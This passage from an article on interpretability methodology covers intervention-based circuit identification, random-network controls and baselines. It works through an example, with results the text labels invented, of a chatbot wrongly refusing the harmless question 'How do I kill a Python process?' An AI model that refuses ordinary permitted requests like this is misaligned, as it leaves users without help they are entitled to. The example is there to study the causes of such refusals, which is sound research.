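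Researchers can identify the circuit with a different intervention. If they input 0 but force A to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if B were the whole circuit. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both parts. Researchers can therefore tell these circuits apart by intervening inside the network, whereas Anderson's rival theories of mental imagery matched in everything a psychologist could observe from outside.

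That change was easy to choose in a network with two parts. In a large model, researchers may not know which parts back each other up, and the backups may work only in some contexts. Switching off a part that matters can then have no visible effect, because another part takes over. Some methods based on interventions can also produce false results. The paper cites a proof that one popular family of them can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks.

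Some interpretability researchers believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm, however many descriptions seem to fit it. They may be right, but they still need evidence that identifies that algorithm over the alternatives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would choose between explanations partly by virtues such as simplicity, which can rule out many candidates but can't decide between A and B. Others think that better methods will solve these problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far have been statistical controls, such as random baselines, which researchers could apply to every method. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses for later testing.

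### Checking whether a feature explains a refusal

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer the harmless programming question "How do I kill a Python process?" A researcher finds that a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "violent intent" was active and says it explains the refusal. To check, the researcher collects 1,000 questions, half of which the chatbot refuses, and sets some aside for testing. The results below are invented.

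| Check | Result | What would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random-network control | The feature sorts refused from answered questions with 85% accuracy; the best features from 20 random copies manage 58–66% | Random copies doing about as well |
| Known-facts baseline | Known facts give 83% accuracy; adding the feature gives 88% | No improvement |
| Intervention | Suppressing the feature cuts refusals from 100% to 40%; suppressing similar features cuts them to 97% | Similar features having the same effect |
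| Prediction on new inputs | 86% accuracy on new programming questions, 55% on medical ones | Accuracy near 50% on both |

For the random-network control, the researcher trains a new autoencoder on each random copy and searches it for the feature that best predicts the original chatbot's refusals. Repeating the whole search is important because an autoencoder may have 50,000 features, and at p < 0.001 about 50 of them would seem related to refusals by chance, just as some of the salmon's voxels seemed to respond to photographs. Here none of the 20 copies had a feature that predicted refusals as well as the real one, so p is about 0.048. This control can be slow. Each of Korznikov's autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one processor, so 20 would take ten days.

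The known-facts baseline applies Rubinov's remedy. It should include the words in each question, because the feature might detect only the word "kill". It should also include the chatbot's own answer when asked whether the request is dangerous. Without that answer, the elicitation confounder might mislead the researcher. In this example, the feature improves accuracy by five points, so it adds something, but much less than its 85% accuracy on its own suggests. The researcher could also compare questions that contain the same alarming words and see whether the feature is more active on those the chatbot refuses.

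Neither of these checks shows that the feature causes refusals, so the researcher also has to intervene. Suppressing other features that are about equally active tests whether any disturbance would make the chatbot less likely to refuse. The researcher should also read the new answers, because the chatbot may have stopped refusing only because it now produces nonsense. A backup may hide the effect of suppression, so it is also worth activating the feature in questions that the chatbot normally answers. In this example, the chatbot still refuses 40% of the questions with the feature suppressed, so something else must also be able to cause a refusal.

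For the final check, the researcher writes down predictions for new questions before seeing the chatbot's answers. Some of these questions should differ from the original set, such as dangerous requests in mild language. The feature predicts refusals well for programming questions but barely better than guessing for medical ones, half of which the chatbot again refused. The researcher can therefore say that this feature is one cause of the chatbot refusing programming questions, but should look for a different explanation for the medical refusals.
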